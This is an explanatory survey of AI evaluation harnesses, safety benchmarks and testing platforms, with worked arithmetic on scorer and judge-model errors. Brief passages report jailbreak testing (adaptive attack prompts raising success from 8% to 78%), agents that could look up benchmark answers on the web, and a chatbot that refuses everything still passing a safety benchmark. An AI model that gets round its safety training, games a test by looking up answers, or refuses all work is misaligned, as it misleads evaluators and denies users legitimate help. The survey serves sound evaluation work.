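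An evaluation harness is a program that runs a model or agent through a set of tests and scores the results. One harness can run many benchmarks. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), part of Stanford's HELM project, ran 24 language models through five safety benchmarks. It cites a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers had used only 12 to evaluate state-of-the-art models by March 2024. When each developer chooses its own tests, buyers can't compare the results.

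### From task to score

τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, shows how the steps work together. Each task gives a simulated customer a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight, and gives the agent a booking database and the airline's rules. The harness sends the conversation so far to the agent's model, which replies with a message to the customer or a request to use a tool. The harness runs any requested tool, returns the result and repeats the cycle until the agent finishes. A scorer then compares the final database with the correct one, and a report gives the average result over all tasks.

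Each of these steps can go wrong, starting with the tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites a check of τ-bench that found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. An agent that solves such a task correctly may still be marked as failing, which also makes it look overconfident if it was confident in its answer. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, the agents' accuracy and calibration both improved. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026, audits benchmarks question by question to show which abilities they measure.

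The way a harness calls a model can change the score even when the model and the questions stay the same. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from users' problem reports. In one, Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 on a set of trivia questions when the harness ran it with one software library and 0.070 with another, because the libraries differed in how they split up text and generated answers. In another, two harnesses gave the same model different scores on the same benchmark because their prompt wording and scoring rules differed.

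An agent's environment adds further sources of error. The scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, affects the result, so the score reflects both the model and the scaffold. An agent with web access may look up a benchmark's answers instead of working them out. Rabanser and colleagues allowed ten minutes per task on one benchmark, so an agent could fail a task only because it was slow.

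The choice of scorer depends on the task:

| Scorer | Suitable for | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference answer | multiple choice, short facts | rejects a correct answer in an unexpected format |
| Similarity to a reference text | summaries, translations | gives a good answer in different words a low score |
| Check of the final state, such as a database or a program's test results | agents that change something | misses a broken rule along the way, such as a skipped identity check |
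| Judge model, meaning another language model | open-ended text, conduct | misjudges some answers |

Harnesses often combine scoring methods. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* methodology, for example, includes a text pattern that extracts multiple-choice answers and a language model that checks whether two answers are equivalent.

Even a simple scorer can contain a bug that produces plausible numbers. One library's function for intersection over union (IoU), which measures how well a predicted region of an image matches the true one, left out false positives and so calculated a different measure, recall. Suppose a model correctly marks 80 pixels of a pedestrian, misses 20 and wrongly marks 60 pixels of background:

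IoU = 80 ÷ (80 + 20 + 60) = 0.50

recall = 80 ÷ (80 + 20) = 0.80

The function would have reported 0.80 without crashing. Zhao and colleagues recommend testing scorers on cases with known outcomes and against independent implementations.

A test harness's report can be misleading if it leaves out uncertainty. An agent that completes 80 of 100 tasks could have a true success rate from about 71% to 87%, so another agent that completes 76 may be just as good.

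### When a model does the scoring

Judge models make it possible to score thousands of open-ended answers cheaply, but they add their own errors. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, used a judge to score 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. The majority of human experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, which Cohen's kappa (κ) takes into account. The published κ of 0.667 implies a chance agreement of about 50%:

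κ = (0.833 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.667

The judge therefore disagreed with the experts about one time in six. Judge errors could easily account for a gap of two percentage points between models, but the best model in this benchmark scored 38.6 points higher than the worst at avoiding harmful behaviour. Errors are unlikely to explain a gap that large unless the judge favours certain models.

Judge errors matter most when the behaviour being measured is rare. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer 1% of the time, and the judge misses 10% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones:

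measured rate = 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.9%

About 85% of the flagged answers are safe. If the developers cut the true rate of unsafe answers tenfold, to 0.1%, the measured rate falls only to 5.1%, because most of the flags are the judge's false alarms.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

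The correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the tester believes this rate is 5.5% instead of 5%, the estimate falls from 1% to 0.4%. For rare failures, it is better to use the judge to select answers for people to check, and to have them also check a random sample of the answers it accepted.

### The 2026 study of 57 harnesses

Zhao and colleagues studied what harnesses can do and where they fail. They took 45 harnesses from a volunteer-maintained list of machine learning tools, then searched GitHub with 25 phrases such as "evaluation framework". To be included, a harness needed at least 500 stars and some activity in the previous 12 months. They ended up with 57 harnesses, mostly for language models but also for images, speech and robot control. All 57 were active because the researchers excluded inactive projects, so the study does not show that harnesses are better maintained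 than the robustness libraries.

Two researchers read the documentation, ran parts of some harnesses and recorded which functions each one supports.

| Function | Share of harnesses | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Averages or other summary scores | 96.5% | 55 |
| Running many inputs in a batch | 94.7% | 54 |
| Comparison with reference answers | 91.2% | 52 |
| Setting up a judge model | 61.4% | 35 |
| Dashboard of results | 45.6% | 26 |
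| Setting up tests of interactive agents | 28.1% | 16 |
| Uncertainty of scores | 22.8% | 13 |
| Running two models on the same input to compare them | 12.3% | 7 |
| Alert when performance falls between runs | 8.8% | 5 |
| Taking inputs from live traffic | 7.0% | 4 |

The typical harness runs a fixed set of questions and reports an average without showing how much it would vary. Because providers update models often, a team whose harness has no alerts must itself compare each new score with the old one. Without an uncertainty estimate, it can't tell a real decline from chance.

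Only ten of the 57 are full platforms that cover batch tests, agents and live monitoring. Another 23 are suites of standard language-model benchmarks, 12 calculate a narrow set of metrics, and 12 test one ability, such as writing code.

The researchers also analysed 16,560 problem reports from the harnesses' GitHub pages. Missing features caused 24.3% of the problems, poor documentation 20.3% and missing checks on inputs or outputs 17.2%. Wrong calculations caused only 8.3%, or about 1,370 reports. Their true share is probably higher, because users are less likely to notice a plausible wrong score than a crash.

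A language model sorted most of these reports. The researchers refined its instructions until it agreed well with their own labels on a sample of 377, so its agreement on the other reports may be lower. The breakdown by type of harness is less dependable than the overall figures because the paper's text and chart disagree. For harnesses that test one ability, the share of problems attributed to missing features is 42.9% in the text but 28.6% in the chart.

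### How often an agent succeeds repeatedly

An average success rate hides how an agent behaves when people use it again and again. Suppose agent A has an 80% chance of completing any task, and each run is independent. The chance that it completes five in a row is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

If an agent completes a task in 80% of runs and the runs are independent, it will succeed five times in a row only 33% of the time, and ten times in a row 11% of the time. To succeed five times in a row 80% of the time, it would need a success rate of 95.6% per run. But if a tester gives the agent five attempts and counts the task as solved when any of them works, a success rate of 80% per run produces a score of 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%.

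Agent B also succeeds in 80% of runs, but it always completes the same 80% of tasks and fails the rest, so it succeeds five times in a row on 80% of tasks. A company could use agent B for the tasks it can do and give the others to people. It couldn't divide the tasks this way with agent A, which may fail any task on any run.

Rabanser and colleagues designed 12 metrics to show differences like this. They group the metrics into four dimensions, each with scores from 0 to 1.

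| Dimension | Metric | How testers calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | outcome | average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| | choice of actions | similarity between runs in how often the agent takes each type of action |
| | order of actions | similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | resources | steadiness of cost, time and number of calls |
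| Robustness | faults | accuracy when tools fail ÷ normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| | environment | the same, with changed data formats and tool names |
| | prompt | the same, with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | calibration | 1 − expected calibration error |
| | discrimination | AUROC of the agent's stated confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
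| Safety | compliance | share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | harm | 1 − average severity, over tasks in which it breaks a rule |

On outcome consistency, agent A scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 and agent B scores 1. The study estimates p from only five runs, which makes inconsistent agents look more consistent than they are. Agent A would score 0.49 on average from five runs. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy.

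Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and the Brier score. They leave safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster. Instead, they calculate safety separately as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, much like the risk formula of Pan and colleagues.

None of these scores is a reliability figure in the engineering sense, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that nobody can yet specify the operational profile of an agent that may encounter any website or instruction, so they measure behaviour that is already observable.

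### What the tests of 15 models found

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Each agent attempted every task five times.

Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents tended to take similar types of action from run to run but in a different order, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones.

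Calibration improved clearly in newer models. Discrimination, the ability to tell which tasks the model will fail, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence separated successes from failures hardly better than chance, so a company couldn't use it to decide which results to check.

Rewording the instructions lowered some models' accuracy considerably, while tool failures and changed data formats had little effect. The result for tool failures may come partly from the test design. The harness triggers a fault in 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode it then retries the call up to three times itself, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The agent would therefore see a fault in only about 2% of calls:

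0.20 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.021

The newest models broke the fewest rules on τ-bench, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation across all models. Most violations had low or moderate severity, but the scale makes severe ones look milder. In the judge model's instructions, violations scored 6 to 8 out of 10 are "high" severity, with leaks of personal data as an example, but the metric counts them as medium. The highest level also has only four times the weight of the lowest, so deleting a company's database once counts the same as four minor mistakes. The ratio in the earlier pedestrian detector example was 1,000 to 1.

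The judge was GPT-4o, which is older than most of the models it assessed. The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark. With 26 τ-bench tasks, a single task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

### Will capable agents be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from capability, because capability guarantees consistency only when an agent is always right. Agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ as much as A and B do. They expect agents to keep falling short of perfect accuracy because researchers keep making harder benchmarks.

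The reply is a convincing argument for measuring both accuracy and reliability, but the objection becomes stronger as accuracy rises. An agent with a 99% success rate completes five independent tasks in a row 95% of the time, regardless of how its failures are distributed. Long jobs are still a problem, because an agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes 100 independent steps in a row only 37% of the time. The study's finding that reliability lags behind accuracy depends on its choice of metrics and covers no model released after May 2026.

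Rabanser and colleagues also accept that consistency is not always desirable. Someone who asks an agent for ideas may prefer different ones each time.

### AILuminate: a safety benchmark for chatbots

AILuminate tests whether a chatbot gives harmful responses to people who ask for them. The industry association MLCommons developed it with the AI Verify Foundation in Singapore. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe version 1.0, which covers 12 hazards:

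- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas.
- Non-physical hazards: non-violent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy.
- Hazards that depend on the context: sexual content and specialised advice on health, law, finance or elections.

The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. Some are phrased like direct requests from a naive user, and others like requests from someone who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Several language models then assess each response together, which reduces the risk that one judge favours its own developer's models.

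The grade depends on the share of responses that break the rules. All grades except the highest are set by comparing that share with a reference, which is the worse score of the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights.

| Grade | Share of responses that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | up to half the reference |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
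| Fair | from 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference |
| Poor | 3 times the reference or more |

Ghosh and colleagues report that errors by the judge models are the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. They tuned the judges to miss as few violations as possible, so the judges wrongly flag many safe responses. The top grade, Excellent, allows at most 12 violations in 12,000 responses, so a perfectly safe chatbot will usually miss it if the judges wrongly flag more than one safe response in 1,000.

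For the other grades, Ghosh and colleagues argue that the comparison largely cancels this bias, because the judges treat the reference the same way. It helps, but false alarms still make systems look more alike than they are. Suppose the reference breaks the rules in 4% of responses and a new chatbot in 1%. The ratio is 0.25, so the chatbot should be graded Very Good. If the judges catch every violation but wrongly flag 5% of safe responses, the measured rates are 8.8% and 5.95%. The ratio rises to 0.68, which lowers the chatbot's grade to Good.

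The benchmark also leaves out some kinds of harm. Inaccurate medical advice passes if it comes with a disclaimer, because the judges do not check accuracy. A chatbot that refuses every request would have no violations, so a buyer also needs a test of usefulness. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that risk can build up over a long conversation. The benchmark would miss this because every test consists of one prompt and one response.

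Skilled attackers would do better than the simulated users. In a study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to the model it was attacking, and the success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. MLCommons has since added a benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. According to its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of 39 systems had a lower grade under attack than with ordinary prompts, and six fell by two grades. No system earned a grade above Good under attack.

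The standard for a "Good" grade was also low in that test. The published grade boundaries of 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3% imply a reference score of about 15.4%, so a system could earn a "Good" even if the judges flagged 23% of its responses. MLCommons warns that the jailbreak results are unsuitable for high-stakes decisions because of the judges' error rates.

MLCommons publishes AILuminate's hazard definitions, grading formula and 1,200 practice prompts, and developers can request the other 10,800 practice prompts. It keeps the official prompts secret so that developers can't train models on them, and does not reveal which judges it uses or how it combines their verdicts. It also did not name the systems in the jailbreak test. Anyone can run the public prompts on ModelBench, the open-source harness, but they can't reproduce an official grade without the official prompts and judges.

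By 2026, MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* listed safety tests in English, French and Chinese and put the number of models tested at 109. A standard for agents was still in development.

### The main harnesses compared

All the harnesses below except HAL and ModelBench appear in the study by Zhao and colleagues, so they were active around the start of 2026. Inspect comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, and lm-evaluation-harness from the research group EleutherAI. HAL is the Princeton harness that Rabanser and colleagues used.

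| Tool | Model access | Training data | Model types | Input types | Tasks | Run-time support | Basis for the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | black box | not required | language models, including agents | text, images, audio, video | text generation, multi-step tasks | none | documented |
| lm-evaluation-harness | black box for written answers; grey box for most multiple-choice tests | not required | language models | mainly text | text generation, classification | none | documented |
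| HELM | black box; grey box for some tests | not required | language models | text, images | text generation, classification | none | demonstrated by its developers |
| OpenCompass | black or grey box | not required | language models | mainly text | text generation, classification | none | documented |
| VLMEvalKit | black box | not required | language models that accept images | images with text, video | text generation, classification | none | documented |
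| DeepEval | black box; agent tests also need a log of the agent's steps | not required | language models, including agents | text, images | text generation, multi-step tasks | single inputs, through its developer's online service | documented |
| Promptfoo | black box | not required | language models, including agents | mainly text | text generation, multi-step tasks | none | documented |
| TruLens | black box, plus a log of the application's steps | not required | language models, including agents | text | text generation, multi-step tasks | single inputs | documented |
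| HAL | black box | not required | language models used as agents | text, files, web pages | multi-step tasks | none | demonstrated by its developers on 15 models |
| ModelBench | black box | not required | language models | text | text generation | none | demonstrated by its developers |
| Meta-World, RLBench | black box | not required | reinforcement-learning policies | simulated sensor readings; images in RLBench | control | none | documented |

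Nearly all of these tools work with black-box access, so they can test models that companies offer only online. Most multiple-choice tests in lm-evaluation-harness are an exception, because they compare the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, which some providers don't return.

Most harnesses need a prepared set of tasks, so they work only before release. DeepEval and TruLens can also score live traffic, as can Evidently, a drift library that Zhao and colleagues also count as a harness. To do this, they use judge models or rules that need no reference answer, such as requiring that the documents a chatbot retrieved support its reply.

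## Platforms that combine several kinds of test

A team testing a loan classifier might attack the model with one library, calibrate it with another and compare live inputs with the training data using a third. Each library requires the model and data in its own format. A platform puts several kinds of test behind one interface, and many platforms also record each run and produce a report for people who didn't run the tests, such as auditors.

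Records matter because the number of runs grows quickly. NIST's *Motivation*, part of the documentation for its test platform Dioptra, describes a "combinatorial explosion" of attacks, defences, models and datasets. Ten attacks, five defences, four models and three datasets give 600 combinations. Someone who runs these from separate scripts may not know a few months later which model version produced which result.

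A platform can run only the tests that its libraries support. If it uses gradient-based attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), it still needs white-box access and can't use those attacks on a tree ensemble. It may also support less than its libraries do, for example by accepting only tables when a library also handles images. Support can also end, as when the company Giskard announced in *Tabular ML, predictive NLP, and computer vision* that it no longer develops its tests for those kinds of models because it now concentrates on generative AI.

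### Dioptra

NIST's *Workflow Architecture* describes Dioptra as mainly a way to run the user's own code in an organised and reproducible manner. It runs only Python. An evaluation has four parts:

- A task is a Python function that does one thing, such as load a dataset, train a model or create adversarial images. Users store tasks in containers called plugins.
- An entrypoint chains tasks into a workflow, for example to load images, attack them and save the results.
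- A job runs an entrypoint once, with chosen settings, as part of an experiment.
- An artifact is a file that a job saves, such as a trained model, for later jobs to use.

A tester using Dioptra can compare two attack strengths by running the same entrypoint twice with different settings. According to NIST's *Architecture Overview*, Dioptra places each job in a queue, and programs called workers pick up the jobs, run them and record the results. Dioptra can run on a laptop or across several machines. It comes with workers for PyTorch and TensorFlow, and users can build others.

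NIST's *Dioptra* package page lists developers, buyers and auditors among the intended users. The platform saves a snapshot of everything an experiment used, so another team can repeat it. Users have to log in, but the page lists access controls as "coming soon". An auditor with several clients would therefore be safer with a separate installation for each.

Dioptra left its test phase in July 2024 (SC Media, *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*). Version 1.1.0 was released on 19 February 2026, according to the Python package index PyPI (2026). With that version, NIST changed its short description of Dioptra from an environment for security researchers to a platform for assessing trustworthy AI in general. Users still have to supply a test for each property they want to measure.

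Users supply the code, so Dioptra has no fixed list of models, inputs or tasks. NIST's own examples are attacks on vision and audio models. Dioptra runs experiments and does not monitor deployed models.

### AI Verify and Moonshot

Singapore's AI Verify comes with ready-made tests. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), develops it. The testing framework has 11 principles, and the foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* lists 85 criteria in 11 checklists. The technical tests cover only fairness, explainability and robustness. For the other eight principles, AI Verify's report depends on what a company writes about its own processes.

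The toolkit's fairness tests compare error rates between groups, such as how often a model rejects creditworthy men and how often it rejects creditworthy women. The explainability tests estimate how much each input feature affects the predictions. The robustness tests alter tabular data with a boundary attack, or images with effects such as blur, and compare the model's accuracy before and after.

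The tests are black-box, but the type of data they accept depends on how the user connects the model. The table is based on AI Verify Foundation's *Standalone model vs Model pipeline*.

| How the user connects the model | Supported frameworks | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads the model | scikit-learn, LightGBM, XGBoost, TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch | tables |
| Uploads the model with its data preparation steps | scikit-learn, Keras, PyTorch | tables, images |
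| Connects to an online interface | any | tables |

A company whose image classifier runs on a vendor's server can't use the blur test, even though the test needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs.

AI Verify Foundation's *FAQs* list further limits. Uploaded models must perform regression or binary classification, although the foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide* also lists multiclass classification. Files can be no larger than 4 GB, and users must convert text categories into numbers. A boundary attack may then treat a category as a quantity and produce impossible records, as BoundaryAttack did in the AURORA tests. Testers should check the altered records before they trust the accuracy figure.

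The FAQs recommend 100 test records and warn that using more will take longer. One hundred records are too few to support most claims about reliability, and fairness results can be even less certain. If only five of the records are for creditworthy applicants from a minority group, one wrong rejection changes the error rate for those applicants by 20 percentage points.

The foundation has kept the toolkit up to date. Version 2.0.0 of its test engine was released in April 2025, according to piwheels' *aiverify-test-engine* (2025), and the package tracker depscope.dev listed version 2.2.1 a year later.

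IMDA offers a separate open-source tool, Moonshot, for applications built on language models. It sends benchmark questions and automated attacks to the application to test for four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. These risks come from IMDA's voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). Developers can set Moonshot to run whenever they update the application, and can use the results in an AI Verify report. The first tests are for applications that answer questions, so they would not suit an agent that books flights.

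### Confiance.ai and safeAI-kit

The French research programme Confiance.ai combines robustness tools with a procedure for using them before deployment. Awadid and Robert describe the procedure in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*. Engineers first set a limit on how much the model's behaviour may change when the data is altered by a given amount. They then choose a tool, alter the test data and compare the results with those on unaltered data.

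Suppose a weld inspection model is allowed to lose at most five percentage points of accuracy at blur level 4. If it loses six, the engineers reduce the blur until the loss is acceptable and report that level. If it loses 30, they can stop and report the failure. The procedure does not define how large the excess must be for them to stop. A model that passes only at blur level 3 has still failed the original requirement, so a report should give both levels.

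The programme provides seven components:

| Component | What it tests | Data or models |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Attack Characterization | resistance to attacks from ART | neural networks |
| AIMOS | whether the output responds as it should to a known alteration | a wide range of models |
| Amplification Method | effect of noise, blur and dead pixels | images, time series |
| Non-overlapping Corruption Benchmarker | loss of accuracy under simulated natural corruption | neural networks for images |
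| Time-series Robustness Characterizer | effect of noise | time series |
| Chiru | effect of noise and blur, shown in a graphical interface | users must add support for their model's format |
| ML watermarking | whether a hidden mark of ownership survives attacks | watermarked models |

The last one protects a model's owner and does not measure reliability or safety. AIMOS links its alterations to physical causes, such as motion blur to camera vibration and missing lines to a broken sensor. This helps engineers choose alterations that could occur in their factory. Confiance.ai's partners tried the framework on weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual quality control. The results are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well the tools worked.

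The German testing company IABG built safeAI-kit for its own assessments and future audits. *SafeAI-Kit*, by Eisl, Bernhardt and colleagues, describes five modules covering datasets, performance, robustness, uncertainty and explainability, with the results combined in one report. The paper does not list the models, inputs or tasks the kit supports.

### Explabox

Explabox comes from a research lab of the Dutch police, who use it on their own models. *The Explabox* (2024) divides the analysis into four steps:

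- Explore describes the data, for example the length of the texts and the number in each class.
- Examine measures performance and shows which texts the model got wrong.
- Explain estimates which words led to a prediction.
- Expose alters the texts or compares groups. It can test whether typing errors reduce accuracy, whether certain characters crash the model, and whether performance differs by country of origin.

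Explabox accepts any classification or regression model that a Python function can call, and its developers accurately describe it as "model-agnostic". But the first full release works only with text. The developers planned to add tables, images and audio. Users can view the results in an interactive notebook or export them as a fixed report. The tests use a prepared dataset, so Explabox does not evaluate live inputs.

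### The Dutch government's comparison

The Dutch interior ministry scored five tools against a checklist in MinBZK's *Comparison of tools for transparency of algorithmic decision making*. Each requirement has a weight: 4 for a "must", 3 for a "should", 2 for a "could" and −1 for a "won't". The assessors rated how fully a tool met each requirement, from 0 to 1:

score = Σ weight × degree to which the tool meets the requirement

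| Category | AI Assessment Tool | AI Verify | IBM 360 toolkit | VerifyML | Holistic AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 22.85 | 36 | 20 | 42 | 17 |
| Reliability | 15.4 | 13 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Usability | 13 | 9.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Help and documentation | 0.55 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Performance efficiency | 11 | 7.5 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Maintainability | 25.6 | 15.8 | 29 | 24.5 | 23.5 |
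| Security | 7.5 | 8.3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Compatibility | 11 | 12.5 | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Accessibility | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Portability | 11.4 | 10.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Deployment | 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Legal and compliance | 19 | 19 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 140.6 | 136.3 | 120.7 | 120.1 | 108.2 |

The winner, AI Assessment Tool, has no technical tests. It helps people complete assessments and record their discussions, so by the definition used here it is closer to a checklist than a tool. It won because most categories concern the quality of the software, such as how easy it is to maintain, rather than what it can measure. Raising the weight of functionality by just over a third would put AI Verify first.

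Adding up the scores also makes a "must" optional in practice. A tool that misses one loses four points, which it can regain by meeting two "coulds". A team that needs a particular test should first exclude the tools that lack it, then score the rest.

The assessors' notes are more useful than the totals. They found AI Verify's technical tests slow and inflexible, and its error messages hard to understand. VerifyML scored highest for functionality, but its developers had stopped working on it. The IBM toolkit had many tests from recent research but didn't support written assessments. MinBZK doesn't give a date or say which versions it tested, so the criticisms of AI Verify may not apply to version 2.0.

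### From legal requirements to measurements

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, but neither the law nor the technical standards specify exactly how to measure compliance. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe a certification scheme meant to fill this gap, developed with the Swiss certification company CertX. They drew on 38 laws, standards and guidelines to write objectives, each with one or more "means of compliance", which can be processes to follow, documents to provide or technical methods to apply.

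For example, one objective is that the applicant should define metrics for performance and reliability. To comply, the applicant must choose metrics for each task, state the expected performance on training, validation and test data, and justify the choice. The certifier can then measure the model's performance and compare it with what the applicant expected. Since the applicant sets the expected performance, the certifier also has to judge whether it is high enough.

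| Area | Objectives | Means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 |
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |

Forster and colleagues reviewed 95 technical methods and selected 50 for testing, based on relevance, running time, and the computing power and information they need. Most of the software came from existing libraries, including ART and UQ360. An automated pipeline repeats the tests whenever the model's code or data changes. The researchers tried the scheme on two image systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites.

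Forster and colleagues found no established technical methods or metrics for some areas, including human oversight, which has the most objectives. A certifier can check that an operator has a stop button and written instructions, but has no standard way to measure whether the operator would notice an error in time. They also warn that developers built most test libraries without regard to regulation, so it is not entirely clear whether the results can serve as evidence of compliance.

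Fairness has many metrics but no agreement on which to use, and the scheme does not cover it yet. An invented example shows why the choice matters. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A would repay a loan, compared with 20 of 100 in group B. In both groups, a model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not:

group A: 40 + 10 = 50 approved, of whom 80% repay

group B: 16 + 16 = 32 approved, of whom 50% repay

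A lending model can pass a fairness test that compares error rates between groups, among people who would repay and among people who would not, but fail one that compares the groups' repayment rates among approved applicants. AI Verify offers both kinds of metric, so a company could report whichever looks better unless someone chooses the metric in advance.

Language models are another gap, and Forster and colleagues expect to need new requirements and methods for them. In *Coverage of LLM Trustworthiness Metrics in the Current Tool Landscape*, Helmer, Stein and colleagues found 43 metrics for monitoring such models in April 2025, of which 28 concerned robustness and only four privacy. Two of those four, G-Eval and DAG, are general methods in which a judge model scores outputs on whatever criteria the tester describes.

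Testing tools also need standards, because a bug in a tool can produce false evidence about every model it tests, as with the library that reported recall as intersection over union. The German standards body DIN was developing DIN SPEC 92006, on requirements for AI testing tools, when Eisl and colleagues described safeAI-kit. IABG contributed to the document and aligned safeAI-kit with the draft. An earlier document, DIN SPEC 92005, sets requirements and recommendations for measuring uncertainty in machine learning.

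Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for testing generative AI systems with benchmarks and attacks. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes the standard as building on two tools, AI Verify and the Starter Kit.

Singapore also accredits companies that test generative AI applications, and AI Verify Foundation's *News* page reports a first group of accredited firms. Under the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, accreditation lasts 12 months and shows that a firm is competent to test for a defined set of risks. It does not certify the systems the firm tests, and an assessment does not cover later changes to a system.

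### The platforms compared

| Tool | Model access | Training data | Model types | Input types | Tasks | Run-time support | Basis for the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dioptra | black, grey or white box, depending on the user's code | depends on the user's code | any that Python code can run | any | any | none | documented |
| AI Verify | black box, but users must upload image models | not required | tree ensembles, neural networks, other traditional models | tables, images | classification, regression | none | documented |
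| Moonshot | black box | not required | language models | text | text generation | none | documented |
| Confiance.ai robustness components | black or white box, depending on the component | not required | mainly neural networks | images, time series | classification, regression (forecasting) | none | documented; trial results confidential |
| safeAI-kit | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | none documented | documented in outline |
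| Explabox | black box; grey box for some explanations | not required | any classifier or regression model | text | classification, regression | none | documented; in use by its developers |

None of these platforms evaluates live predictions. Moonshot can repeat its tests on a schedule, which may reveal that an application has become worse, but it won't stop a wrong answer from reaching a user.

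## Which combinations have no tool

A platform can only run tests that someone has written, so a team may find that nothing fits its system. A claim that no tool exists depends on how thorough the search was, because a single working example would disprove it.

### How to establish a gap

The work starts with a list of combinations, and even a coarse version of the five attributes makes a long one. Suppose access has two levels (with or without the model's internals). There are five model types (tree ensembles, other traditional models, neural networks, reinforcement-learning policies and language models), five input types, five tasks, and run-time support or none:

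2 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 500

A team may also want several kinds of evaluation for each combination, such as attacks, proofs and monitors, so the full list runs into the thousands.

Many of these combinations make no sense. Model type, input type and task give 125 combinations, and three rules remove 51 of them:

- Object detectors work on images, so object detection on the other four input types goes (20 combinations).
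- Only language models generate text (20 combinations).
- Reinforcement-learning policies only choose actions, so the other tasks don't apply to them (another 11).

Each of the remaining 74 combinations can have either of two levels of access and either of two levels of run-time support, which makes 296 of the original 500. Rare combinations should stay on the list. For example, a policy that controls traffic lights may take a road network, which is a graph, as input.

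In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 148 tools for auditing AI systems from academic studies, news articles, government reports and existing lists, and sorted them into categories. They then searched Google and GitHub for more tools in the categories that had few, and followed links from the tools they already had, until they found no new kinds of tool. This added 181 tools by October 2022. They added another 61 by September 2023, so any gap identified in October 2022 would have been based on only 84% of the final list.

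Two separate searches can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose one finds 20 tools, the other finds 15, and 10 appear in both. If the searches are independent, the first found about two-thirds of everything there is, because it found 10 of the second's 15:

estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the searches found 25 tools, so about five are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because most searches tend to find well-known tools and so overlap more than independent searches would.

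Someone then has to run the candidate tools on a small model of the right kind, because reading the documentation is not enough. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment (A Comparative and Replicability Study)*, two of the three monitors crashed on a type of data that was new to them. The last step is to record the date, the search terms, the places searched and the versions tried, so that others can repeat the search and disprove its conclusion if it is wrong.

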